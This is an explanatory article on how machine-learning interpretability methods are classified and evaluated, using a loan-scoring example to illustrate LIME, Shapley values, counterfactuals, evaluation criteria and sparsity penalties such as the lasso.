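# Objective and human-centred criteria for classifying interpretability methods

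## Interpretability methods and how they are sorted

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model does and why. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present a model in terms that a human understands, and no stricter definition is generally accepted. People used interpretable models before the field had a name. Gauss and Legendre used linear regression at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and research on rule-based learning began around the middle of the twentieth, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) recount in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The number of publications on interpretability began to grow rapidly only around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

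The term "interpretability method" covers both models whose form is simple enough for people to read and procedures that explain an already trained model. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in calling work on readable models "interpretable" machine learning and work on explaining opaque ones "explainable" machine learning. Many other authors use the two words interchangeably.

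### A model that scores loans

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs whose details come from data rather than from a programmer. For example, a lender that wants to predict who will repay might have a record of each past applicant's annual income, existing debts, and number of late payments in the last two years. These three figures are the features. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the record of who repaid as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed, and the lender uses the trained model to score new applicants.

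A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose training produces this one, with income and debts in thousands of pounds:

score = income − debts − 5 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and three late payments scores 30 − 10 − 15 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. Lenders also have a legal reason to care about interpretability, because two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require creditors to give reasons for a rejection (*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic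 Recourses for Machine Learning*, 2020).

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. Each internal node holds a test on one feature, and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. A small tree for the same lender might first test whether the applicant has two or more late payments. If so, the lender approves the applicant only if their income is at least £45,000. If not, it refuses the applicant only if their debts are above £20,000. The applicant above has three late payments and an income below £45,000, so the tree also gives a refusal, after two tests.

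Each path through a tree can be written as an if-then rule, such as "if late payments are two or more and income is below £45,000, refuse". The loan tree has four leaves and so gives four rules. An algorithm can also learn a rule set directly, without a tree. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes the two by whether their rules can overlap. Rules from a tree never overlap, because each case reaches exactly one leaf. In a directly learned set, two rules may fit the same applicant and give different decisions, and the designer has to order or weight the rules to settle the conflict.

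Most of the models that prompted the current interest in interpretability are unlike these. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a non-linear step between layers. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Anyone with access to the network can read the weights, but they will not learn from them why the loan was refused.

### Sorting by construction

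*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers that classify interpretability methods and found only three distinctions that appear in all of them.

Interpretability methods differ in the stage at which interpretability enters. Designers can restrict training to forms that people can read, which makes the model interpretable by design, or they can leave the model alone and apply an explanation method after training ("post hoc"). Methods also differ in scope, since a local explanation accounts for one decision and a global one for the behaviour of the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim link scope to purpose: someone who wants to know why a bank turned down a particular loan needs a local explanation, while a scientist looking for general patterns, or an auditor looking for bias, needs a global one. Post hoc methods are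 further divided into model-specific methods, which work on one kind of model because they use its internal parts, and model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs.

Six methods that recur throughout the literature show how the scheme works, and where it strains.

The loan formula is a sparse linear model, meaning that it uses few features, and it is interpretable by design. Its three weights describe the whole model, and the three products (30, −10 and −15) account for one decision. A short tree is also interpretable by design. The drawing of the tree is the global explanation, and the path an applicant takes through it is the local one.

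Now suppose that the lender replaces the formula with a neural network. One way to explain a refusal is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The procedure creates many variations on the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the original model on each. It gives more weight to the variations closest to the original case and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

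L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L is the error of g in approximating f near x, and Ω is a penalty on the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models with a cap on the number of features.

They also showed that such an explanation can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94% of texts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

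Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. A popular version uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are the features and the payout is the prediction. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant earns £35,000, owes £8,000 and has one late payment, the average score is 22. The refused applicant scores 17 points less, of which income accounts for 5, debts for 2 and late payments for 10. Shapley values are model-agnostic, but other models require much more computation. Saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their influence on its classification, usually use the internal gradients of a neural network and are therefore model-specific.

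A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, and giving one does not require access to the inside of the model. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted one with £45,000. The formula above gives the same answer, since 45 − 10 − 15 = 20. A clean payment record would also have been enough (30 − 10 − 0 = 20), but paying off every debt would not (30 − 0 − 15 = 15). Wachter and colleagues accept that a decision can have several counterfactuals. They look for small changes, but add that the smallest is not always the most helpful. The applicant cannot undo a late payment from last year, for example, so the income figure may be more useful to them.

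The sixth method, the sparse autoencoder, comes from research on language models. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of an existing model from only a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit will match a recognisable concept. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the technique. Researchers apply it after the existing model has been trained, and it works only on neural networks. It is harder to classify as local or global, because the full set of units describes one layer of the network across all inputs, while the units active at a given moment describe a single input.

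| Method | Stage | What it explains | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | By design | Whole model and each decision | Itself |
| Short decision tree | By design | Whole model and each decision | Itself |
| LIME | After training | One decision | Any model |
| Feature attribution | After training | One decision | Any model (Shapley values) or neural networks (most saliency maps) |
| Counterfactual explanation | After training | One decision | Any model |
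| Sparse autoencoder | After training | Activity inside the network | Neural networks |

Not everyone would fill in the last row this way. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do put sparse autoencoders in the same group as LIME. They count a method as interpretable "by design" if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. An ordinary sparse autoencoder fails this test because it approximates the network's activity from outside and leaves some error. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) instead treats mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a network, as a third branch alongside interpretability by design and explanation after training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide methods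 more finely, into behavioural, concept-based, input-attribution, probing and mechanistic. For comparing methods by their properties, the test of Gao and colleagues is probably the most useful of these, since it separates explanations that could misdescribe the model from those that are part of it.

The older methods are no easier to classify. Speith found LIME listed under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance", depending on the author, and counterfactuals under both "local" and "example-based" explanation. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online interpretability textbook, gives cases where interpretability by design can't be separated from explanation after training. For example, multiplying a linear model's weights by the applicant's values looks like reading the model, but subtracting the averages turns the result into Shapley values, a standard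 method for explaining any model after training.

### Sorting by what a method examines

Molnar and colleagues also distinguish local from global methods and model-specific from model-agnostic ones, but they mainly sort methods by what the analyst examines. Some methods analyse the components of a model, such as the weights of a linear formula, the tests in a tree, or the image patterns that activate one part of a neural network. Others, such as Shapley values and counterfactuals, study sensitivity by changing the inputs and recording how the outputs respond. Surrogate methods, such as LIME, combine the two by using inputs and outputs to train a readable copy of the model and then analysing the copy's components. Sparse autoencoders were not yet in use on language models when the paper appeared, but they would fit best under components, although these components belong to an approximation.

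An advantage of this arrangement over sorting by construction is that each group has its own type of failure. Component analysis needs parts that are individually meaningful, and it ties the analyst to one type of model. Sensitivity analysis can test a model on inputs unlike those in its training data. If income and debts usually rise together in the lender's records, varying income alone produces unrealistic applicants, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. A surrogate can be a poor approximation of the original model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that, for LIME, there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is strongly non-linear even close to the case in question.

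### Why construction does not settle understanding

Both schemes describe how a method works, but not whether people can understand it. Linear models and trees are not understandable simply because of their form, as two large examples show.

If the loan formula had a thousand terms instead of three, it would still be a linear model, and anyone could still look up the weight on a given feature. But checking one refusal by hand would take a thousand multiplications, or nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect a user to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected. Each weight also becomes less informative, because it depends on which other features are in the formula. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending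 on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

A decision tree with 5,000 nodes has about 2,500 leaves, each corresponding to a rule, which is far more than anyone can hold in mind. Yet if the tree is well balanced, each applicant passes through only 11 or 12 tests. A loan officer could follow a single decision in a minute without knowing how the model treats applicants in general. Lipton notes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it, so whether the model is simple enough to follow must be judged separately from whether a single decision is. Even the path may be a worse explanation than it looks, because according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), it can contain arbitrarily many redundant features, which could be removed without weakening the reason for the answer.

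Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Papers that call such models interpretable often limit their size. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) counts trees as interpretable when the designer restricts the number of features, the number of nodes and the depth, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard trees so that a person can work through them. These limits address the objection about large models, but they also support Lipton's conclusion that a model's type alone does not make it interpretable. Someone still has to decide which measure of size to use and where to set the limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes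 (representative examples).

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) argues that a model built to be interpretable must also have variables that make sense, however small it is. If the lender had first combined income, debts and late payments into a statistical index, a decision tree with a single test on that index would be tiny, but the applicant would still learn nothing from it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) holds that an interpretable model needs no further explanation unless it is too complex for the person reading it, so whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the reader.

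The way a method is built can guarantee that its explanations are accurate. The original loan formula is both the explanation and the computation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent the model. LIME offers no such guarantee. But an accurate explanation can still be unusable, and apart from this guarantee, knowing how a method was built does not show how accurate or usable its explanations are.

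Classifying interpretability methods therefore requires criteria, some of which a computer can calculate while others require tests on people. Sparsity is how few parts a model or explanation uses, whether those are features, rules or weights. Monotonicity means that raising a given input either never lowers the output or never raises it. The small loan tree breaks this rule, because an applicant with an income of £50,000 and debts of £30,000 is refused with one late payment but approved with two. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects the model it explains. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

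## Objective and human-centred criteria

Some researchers measure interpretability by calculating a quantity from the model, such as the number of nodes in a tree. Others have people judge the model or work with it, and record how they respond. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, call these the heuristic-based and user-based approaches. Calculated scores were in use well before the current boom in interpretability research, and Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, trace fidelity and comprehensibility scores for rule-based models back to 1995.

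Bibal and Frénay found limits to both heuristics and user surveys. An algorithm can minimise a heuristic during training, along with the error rate, but most heuristics fit only one type of model. A node count, for example, can't be applied to a support vector machine, which classifies cases with a mathematical boundary and has no nodes. A user survey can compare models of different types, but participants see a representation of each model, such as a drawing, a table or a list of written rules, and they may understand one representation of the same model better than another. Bibal and Frénay even suggest that people only ever compare the interpretability of representations, not of models.

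### Three levels of evaluation

Most later authors use the classification that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of their *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that researchers relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in how close they are to real use.

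Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing a real task. The lender could have its loan officers review actual refusals, some with explanations and some without, and count how many mistaken refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of doctors making diagnoses and a homework-hint system that researchers judge by students' later test results. They also want a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person helps someone else with the same task. Success is strong evidence because the evaluation tests the system's intended purpose, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit.

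Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants, but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three such tasks. In binary forced choice, the participant picks the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output.

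Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy, such as treating sparser models as more interpretable, and then shows that a new method scores better on it than other methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

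They do not say which proxies are best, but they do suggest how to find out. Imagine a large grid with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and in each cell a record of how well people did that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the grid could then reveal a few underlying factors that explain why some methods suit some tasks. Filling in the grid would be very expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim list factors that cheaper experiments could test first. The factors that concern methods are about "cognitive chunks", their term for the basic units of an explanation:

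- The form of the chunks. They may be raw features such as income, derived features that mean something to an expert, or whole examples.
- The number of chunks. This may depend on their form, since one example can carry much more information than one feature.
- Compositionality, or whether the chunks are organised into larger units. A lender could define "debt burden" from income and debts, and then state its rules in terms of debt burden.
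- Monotonicity and other interactions. It may matter whether the chunks combine in linear or monotone ways, and some kinds of function may come more naturally to people than others.
- Uncertainty and randomness, and how well people understand measures of them.

The list consists of hypotheses, so whether sparsity and monotonicity help interpretability is still an open question. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the answer to vary with the task and the user. A doctor at the bedside has little time, while a scientist may have hours. An expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know to a smaller, more opaque one.

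### Two-way splits

Later surveys often reduce the three levels to two. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and divided evaluations into objective ones, which use metrics and automated procedures, and human-centred ones, which draw on people's feedback or judgement. Molnar and colleagues use "objective" for metrics that can be expressed mathematically and "human-centred" for studies with experts or lay people. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the various schemes as equivalent, apart from the number of categories.

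| Scheme | Without people | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Bibal and Frénay | Heuristic-based | User-based |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Functionally grounded | Human-grounded, application-grounded |
| Vilone and Longo | Objective | Human-centred |
| Molnar and colleagues | Objective | Human-centred |

"Computed criterion" is a more neutral name for the middle column, since it means only that a program can calculate the score from the model or the explanation. The merged category on the right gives the same label to a trial with doctors treating patients and an online questionnaire for students, although Doshi-Velez and Kim separated them because they differ so much as evidence.

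Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, start from what can go wrong when someone uses a model to learn about the world. The model may misrepresent the patterns in the data, which is a failure of predictive accuracy. The interpretation method may misrepresent what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy, close to what others call fidelity. An interpretation that is accurate in both respects may still lack relevancy if it gives its audience no insight into the problem they care about.

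Suppose the loan formula wrongly predicts the behaviour of a third of borrowers. Its predictive accuracy is poor, but its descriptive accuracy is perfect, because the formula is its own explanation. If a neural network is right about 95% of borrowers but its LIME explanation fits it badly, predictive accuracy is high and descriptive accuracy is low. A strange explanation may accurately describe a bad model or misdescribe a good one, so it helps to name the two errors separately. Murdoch and colleagues add that average predictive accuracy is not enough, since a model's errors may fall mostly on one class of cases.

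A program can estimate both kinds of accuracy, but relevancy depends on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues note that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different but consistent interpretations of the same model. The scheme therefore separates computed criteria from human-centred ones, but requires an interpretation to meet both.

### Whether a person takes part, and what the test records

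In the two-way splits, "objective" means that no person takes part in the measurement. In everyday speech it usually means that the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, is objective only in the everyday sense. Suppose a loan officer has the loan formula and an applicant's details: an income of £40,000, debts of £12,000 and one late payment. The score is 40 − 12 − 5 = 23, so the lender approves the loan. An officer who predicts "approve" is right, no matter who marks the test. If the researcher instead asks the officer to rate from 1 to 5 how well they understand the formula, the answer is an opinion.

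Speith and Langer file questions with right and wrong answers under "human-centred" because participants have to answer them, but mention in a footnote that psychologists might call the same questions objective. The other schemes also blur the distinction between objective and human-centred criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded level includes both forward simulation, which tests performance, and the forced choice between explanations, which records a preference. Bibal and Frénay say that the user-based approach cannot quantify interpretability. That may be true of a survey that asks which of two models is more understandable, but they also describe an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues that measured how accurately and quickly people answered questions about a model, and recorded how confident they felt. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018)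 uses such a measurement to define comprehensibility. By its definition, one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

It is clearer to ask separately whether a person takes part in the test and whether the test records a performance or an opinion.

| | Performance, or a property anyone can check | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No person takes part** | How often a surrogate model gives the same output as the original | How far a saliency map overlaps with the image regions that annotators had marked as important |
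| **A person takes part** | Forward simulation: how many of the model's outputs the person predicts correctly | Self-report: how strongly the person agrees with "I understand how the algorithm works" |

The top right cell contains computed scores that depend on people's opinions, which can enter through data collected earlier. Sokol and Vogt describe evaluations that compare explanations with human annotations, such as the marked image regions in the table. The calculation is automatic and repeatable, but the score measures agreement with what the annotators thought the model should use. If a model relied on the background of a photograph, an explanation that correctly revealed this would score badly.

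Vilone and Longo also list as objective a study in which a company used two explanation methods in forecasting its sales and then tracked its sales performance. People took part in that study, so "objective" here can only refer to how the outcome was scored. Speith and Langer, who used Vilone and Longo's review to fill in their own table, reported finding no objective measure of whether explanations achieve their final purpose. The sales study is human-centred by their rule, so the two papers differ only in how they label it.

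The difference between performance and opinion matters because, as Sokol and Vogt report, objective and subjective tests of users sometimes contradict each other. They add that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a system when they do not. They compare this with a psychology experiment in which people who asked to jump the queue at a photocopier were often let through after giving an empty reason, roughly "because I have to make copies". Trust has a similar weakness as a criterion because, as Speith and Langer point out, an explanation may increase trust merely by making an output look justified, without improving anyone's understanding.

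In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) label each criterion with a source (model or human) and a type (objective or subjective). Fidelity comes from the model and is objective, although checking it may require a correct answer verified by people. Perceived understanding is human and subjective, while actual understanding and the quality of the decisions that a person and a system make together are human and objective. They recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because the gap shows whether users are overconfident or underconfident, and either could lead them to use the system badly. Stability, the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations, is labelled both model and human, and both objective and subjective, since someone may have to decide what counts as similar.

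Researchers who involve people in evaluations seem to have favoured asking for their opinions. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that most human-centred evaluations looked at subjective qualities such as satisfaction or just collected feedback, and proposed an objectively scored test to fill the gap. If that is right, objective tests with human participants, such as forward simulation, have been neglected, and "human-centred" has come to suggest subjective evaluation even though it can include objective tests.

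### The case for preferring computed criteria

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, states the usual case for computed criteria. It calls tests on people expensive, slow and less objective, because their results depend on who takes part, and it wants quantitative metrics for a first assessment and for formal comparisons between methods. It also accepts that application-grounded tests provide the strongest evidence of success, so it does not propose to do without people. A stronger version of the argument, which would justify relying on computed criteria whenever researchers compare methods, needs these steps:

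1. Comparing many methods requires a measurement that is affordable and gives the same result whoever carries it out.
2. Computed criteria meet this requirement.
3. Tests on people do not, because the results vary with the participants and each repetition costs time and money.
4. A method that scores better on a computed criterion is easier for people to understand.
5. Researchers should therefore rely on computed criteria when they compare methods.

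Tests on people take more effort than computed criteria. They need participants and may need ethical approval, and Sokol and Vogt observe that a user study is hard to repeat with a revised design, whereas a researcher can easily add another computed metric after an experiment. An algorithm can also optimise computed criteria directly during training, which is not possible with tests on people.

The claim that tests on people are less objective is weaker. Results can vary between groups of participants, but this is a sampling problem that larger or better-chosen groups reduce. A model's accuracy also varies with the cases used to test it, and nobody calls accuracy subjective for that reason. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers use standard machine-learning benchmarks even though these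 also contain human biases, may not match the intended application and took a long time to collect. The comparison is only partly convincing, because anyone can run a new model on an existing benchmark almost for free, while a new explanation method usually needs new participants.

Another objection is that even an exact calculation, free of opinion, doesn't establish which quantity matters. Someone has to choose what to calculate, and that choice can determine which model ranks higher. The loan formula and the small loan tree from the previous section both use three features, so they tie on that count. The formula ranks higher on the length of the full description, with three terms against the tree's four rules. The tree ranks higher on the number of steps needed to reach one decision, because an applicant passes through two tests, whereas the formula takes one multiplication, two subtractions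 and a comparison with the threshold.

Researchers can also choose criteria that suit their own methods. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes this for counterfactual explanations. Many algorithms for generating them optimise particular criteria, and papers introducing a new algorithm generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected criteria. Some criteria conflict, so a method designed for one may do badly on another.

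Defenders of computed criteria can reasonably reply that the judgement is made openly, and that a critic who prefers a different count can calculate it for the same models. Stefanowski himself recommends using several metrics together. Tests on people involve similar choices, since someone has to pick the task, the questions and the participants. The objection therefore shows that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, but not that tests on people are better. The argument then depends more on step 4.

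The link between a good score and human understanding is an empirical claim, and for a long time hardly anyone tested it. Bibal and Frénay quote the computer scientist Michael Pazzani, who remarked in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. According to a 2011 paper they cite, little had changed by then, and in 2016 they wrote that the question of whether heuristics match users' understanding still had "almost no answer". Vilone and Longo go further and call the assumption that bigger models are harder to understand false, citing a study in which users found some larger models more comprehensible than some smaller ones because the larger models gave more information relevant to the classification. That study refutes the assumption as a universal rule, but size could still be a useful guide in many cases.

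One reply to the demand for validation is that some computed criteria are not proxies for understanding. If an explanation names features that the model did not use, it will misinform even a user who understands it perfectly, and asking users how clear they found it will not expose the error. Stumpf and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. This seems right, and it gives fidelity a role that does not depend on step 4. But it only justifies using computed criteria to reject bad explanations, and does not show that the most faithful explanation is the easiest to understand.

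The other reply is that researchers can validate a type of explanation once and rely on computed criteria afterwards. Sokol and Vogt propose something like this. They argue that people have already tested counterfactual explanations thoroughly, so a new algorithm for generating them needs only computed checks that it is correct and meets the requirements of the field where it will be used. Models that are interpretable by design would instead need a test with people in the setting where they will be used, because their explanations are accurate by construction. The proposal would save a great deal of work, but it is in tension with Sokol and Vogt's other conclusion that the results of user tests tend not to generalise beyond the context of the test. If so, a successful test of counterfactuals on loan applicants is weak evidence that they will help doctors.

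Computed criteria are therefore sensible for discarding inaccurate explanations and for comparing versions of a method during development. To support claims about what people understand, they need backing from earlier tests on similar people doing similar tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. Counting nodes is enough to show that a new algorithm produces trees with fewer nodes, but showing that those trees are easier to understand requires evidence from people.

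### Many properties, few tests on people

Researchers have proposed far more criteria than any single evaluation could cover. In a talk summarised in the Dagstuhl report, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of how researchers classify evaluation methods. Across 160 publications, he found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating interpretability methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which excludes evaluations that only involve people, still identified 362 relevant publications and sorted their contributions into 41 groups of metrics.

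Many of the properties overlap, but their names don't reliably show which ones. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use "consistency" for the requirement that identical inputs receive identical explanations, while Stefanowski's paper calls the same requirement "identity". "Completeness" is used for two different properties. Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes ("the whole truth", in contrast to correctness, "nothing but the truth"). The 2020 health-care survey notes that some work on feature attribution instead uses it to mean that the scores add up to the change in the model's output when the features are removed. An explanation could have this second property and still leave out most of what a user would want to know.

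Surveys share few criteria for evaluating explanation methods. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) compared fifteen surveys and sorted their criteria into eleven groups. Only four groups appeared in more than half of the surveys: performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity. Speith suggests stating exactly what is being measured, since understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding the model are different things.

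Suh and colleagues made the most recent large count of how often researchers test their methods on people. They searched the Scopus database for English-language papers and preprints on explainable or interpretable AI, excluding reviews and workshop papers, and found 18,254. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253. Three people read and scored each of these papers. They found that 16 were off topic, 109 contained no test on people, and 128 contained one, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

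That figure is almost certainly too low. The team read only the papers the second search picked out, and the published search terms do not include "user study" or "participants", two of the most natural ways to describe a test on people. A paper whose abstract used only those words would count as having no test. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found 121 user studies in 100 articles from just one part of the field, which suggests that this omission matters. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be imprecise but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

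Smaller counts, some of which Suh and colleagues cite, mostly give higher figures. Nauta and colleagues looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated its method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In a review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, 17 had no user testing. None of the 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had any. The samples differ too much to give a single rate, but in all of them most papers did not test their methods with people. Stefanowski, writing in August 2026, still describes evaluation without people as dominant.

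Existing tests also do not always support strong conclusions. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. The 121 studies in the 2025 review had an average of 95 participants, with a range of 3 to 680, and 81 had fewer than 100. Some papers without a test on people claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no such test. Others compared their explanations with human annotations, which is the kind of evidence in the top right cell of the table.

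## Sparsity

*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) describes the number of terms in a model as the standard measure of its complexity in statistics. Only formulas have terms, so trees, rule sets and explanations each need their own definition of sparsity.

### What to count

The last column of this table applies each definition to the loan formula, the loan tree, or the refused applicant. A lower number always means a sparser model or explanation.

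| Object | What to count | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Non-zero weights | ‖w‖₀ = number of features j with wⱼ ≠ 0 | 3 |
| Decision tree | Leaves, or depth | Number of leaves; largest number of tests on any path | 4 leaves, depth 2 |
| Rule set | Rules, or conditions | Number of rules; sum over all rules of the conditions in each | 4 rules, 8 conditions |
| Feature attribution | Non-zero scores | ‖φ(x)‖₀ = number of features j with φⱼ(x) ≠ 0 | 3 |
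| Counterfactual explanation | Features changed | ‖x′ − x‖₀ = number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ | 1 (income rises to £45,000) |

Here w is the list of weights, φ(x) is the list of attribution scores for the case x, and x′ is the changed case. For neural networks, researchers count non-zero weights or active units.

Different measures of sparsity can rank the same models differently. For example, a decision tree that makes its tests in a chain, with five leaves and a depth of four, has fewer leaves than a balanced tree with eight leaves and a depth of three, but it is deeper.

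An explanation can also be sparser than the model it explains. An applicant with exactly average debts gets an attribution score of zero for debts, so the explanation has only two non-zero scores, although the formula uses all three features. Similarly, a formula with a thousand terms can have a counterfactual that changes only one feature.

None of these counts measures the size of a change or the shape of a feature's effect. A £15,000 rise in income counts as one change, while a £14,000 rise together with a £1,000 cut in debts counts as two. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe sparse additive models, in which each feature contributes through a curve instead of a fixed weight. Such a model with three features has the same feature count as the loan formula, even if each curve rises and falls several times.

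### The count penalty and the lasso

An algorithm can favour sparse models during training by adding a penalty to the error that it minimises. For a linear model that predicts a number, the two main choices are:

Count penalty: ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₀

Absolute-value penalty: ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

In both, yᵢ is the true value for case i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method with the absolute-value penalty is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*. He argued that it gives interpretable models because it tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

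The two penalties are easiest to compare when the features are orthonormal. This means each feature's squared values add up to 1 across the cases, and the products of any two features' values add up to 0. The algorithm can then set each weight separately. If a weight would be b without a penalty, the algorithm sets it to the w that minimises ½(b − w)² plus the penalty on w.

Suppose the unpenalised weights are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. The lasso then adds a penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight. Moving a weight w from zero towards its unpenalised value b reduces the error at a rate of b − w, so the algorithm stops when this rate has fallen to 0.5. This gives 2.5 for the largest weight and 0.7 for the middle one. The smallest weight stays at zero because its rate starts at only 0.4, which is already below 0.5. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

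The count penalty adds 0.5 for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. Giving a feature its full weight reduces the error by ½b², which is 4.5, 0.72 and 0.08 for the three features. Only the last is below 0.5, so the algorithm drops that feature. It keeps the other two at full weight, because shrinking them would increase the error without reducing the penalty. Any λ between 0.08 and 0.72 would give the same result.

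| Weight without a penalty | Count penalty | Lasso | Penalty on squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The last column shows ridge regression, which adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the error. It shrinks every weight but doesn't normally set any to zero, so it doesn't produce sparse models. The formulas for all three columns are in the lecture notes *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, by Ryan Tibshirani.

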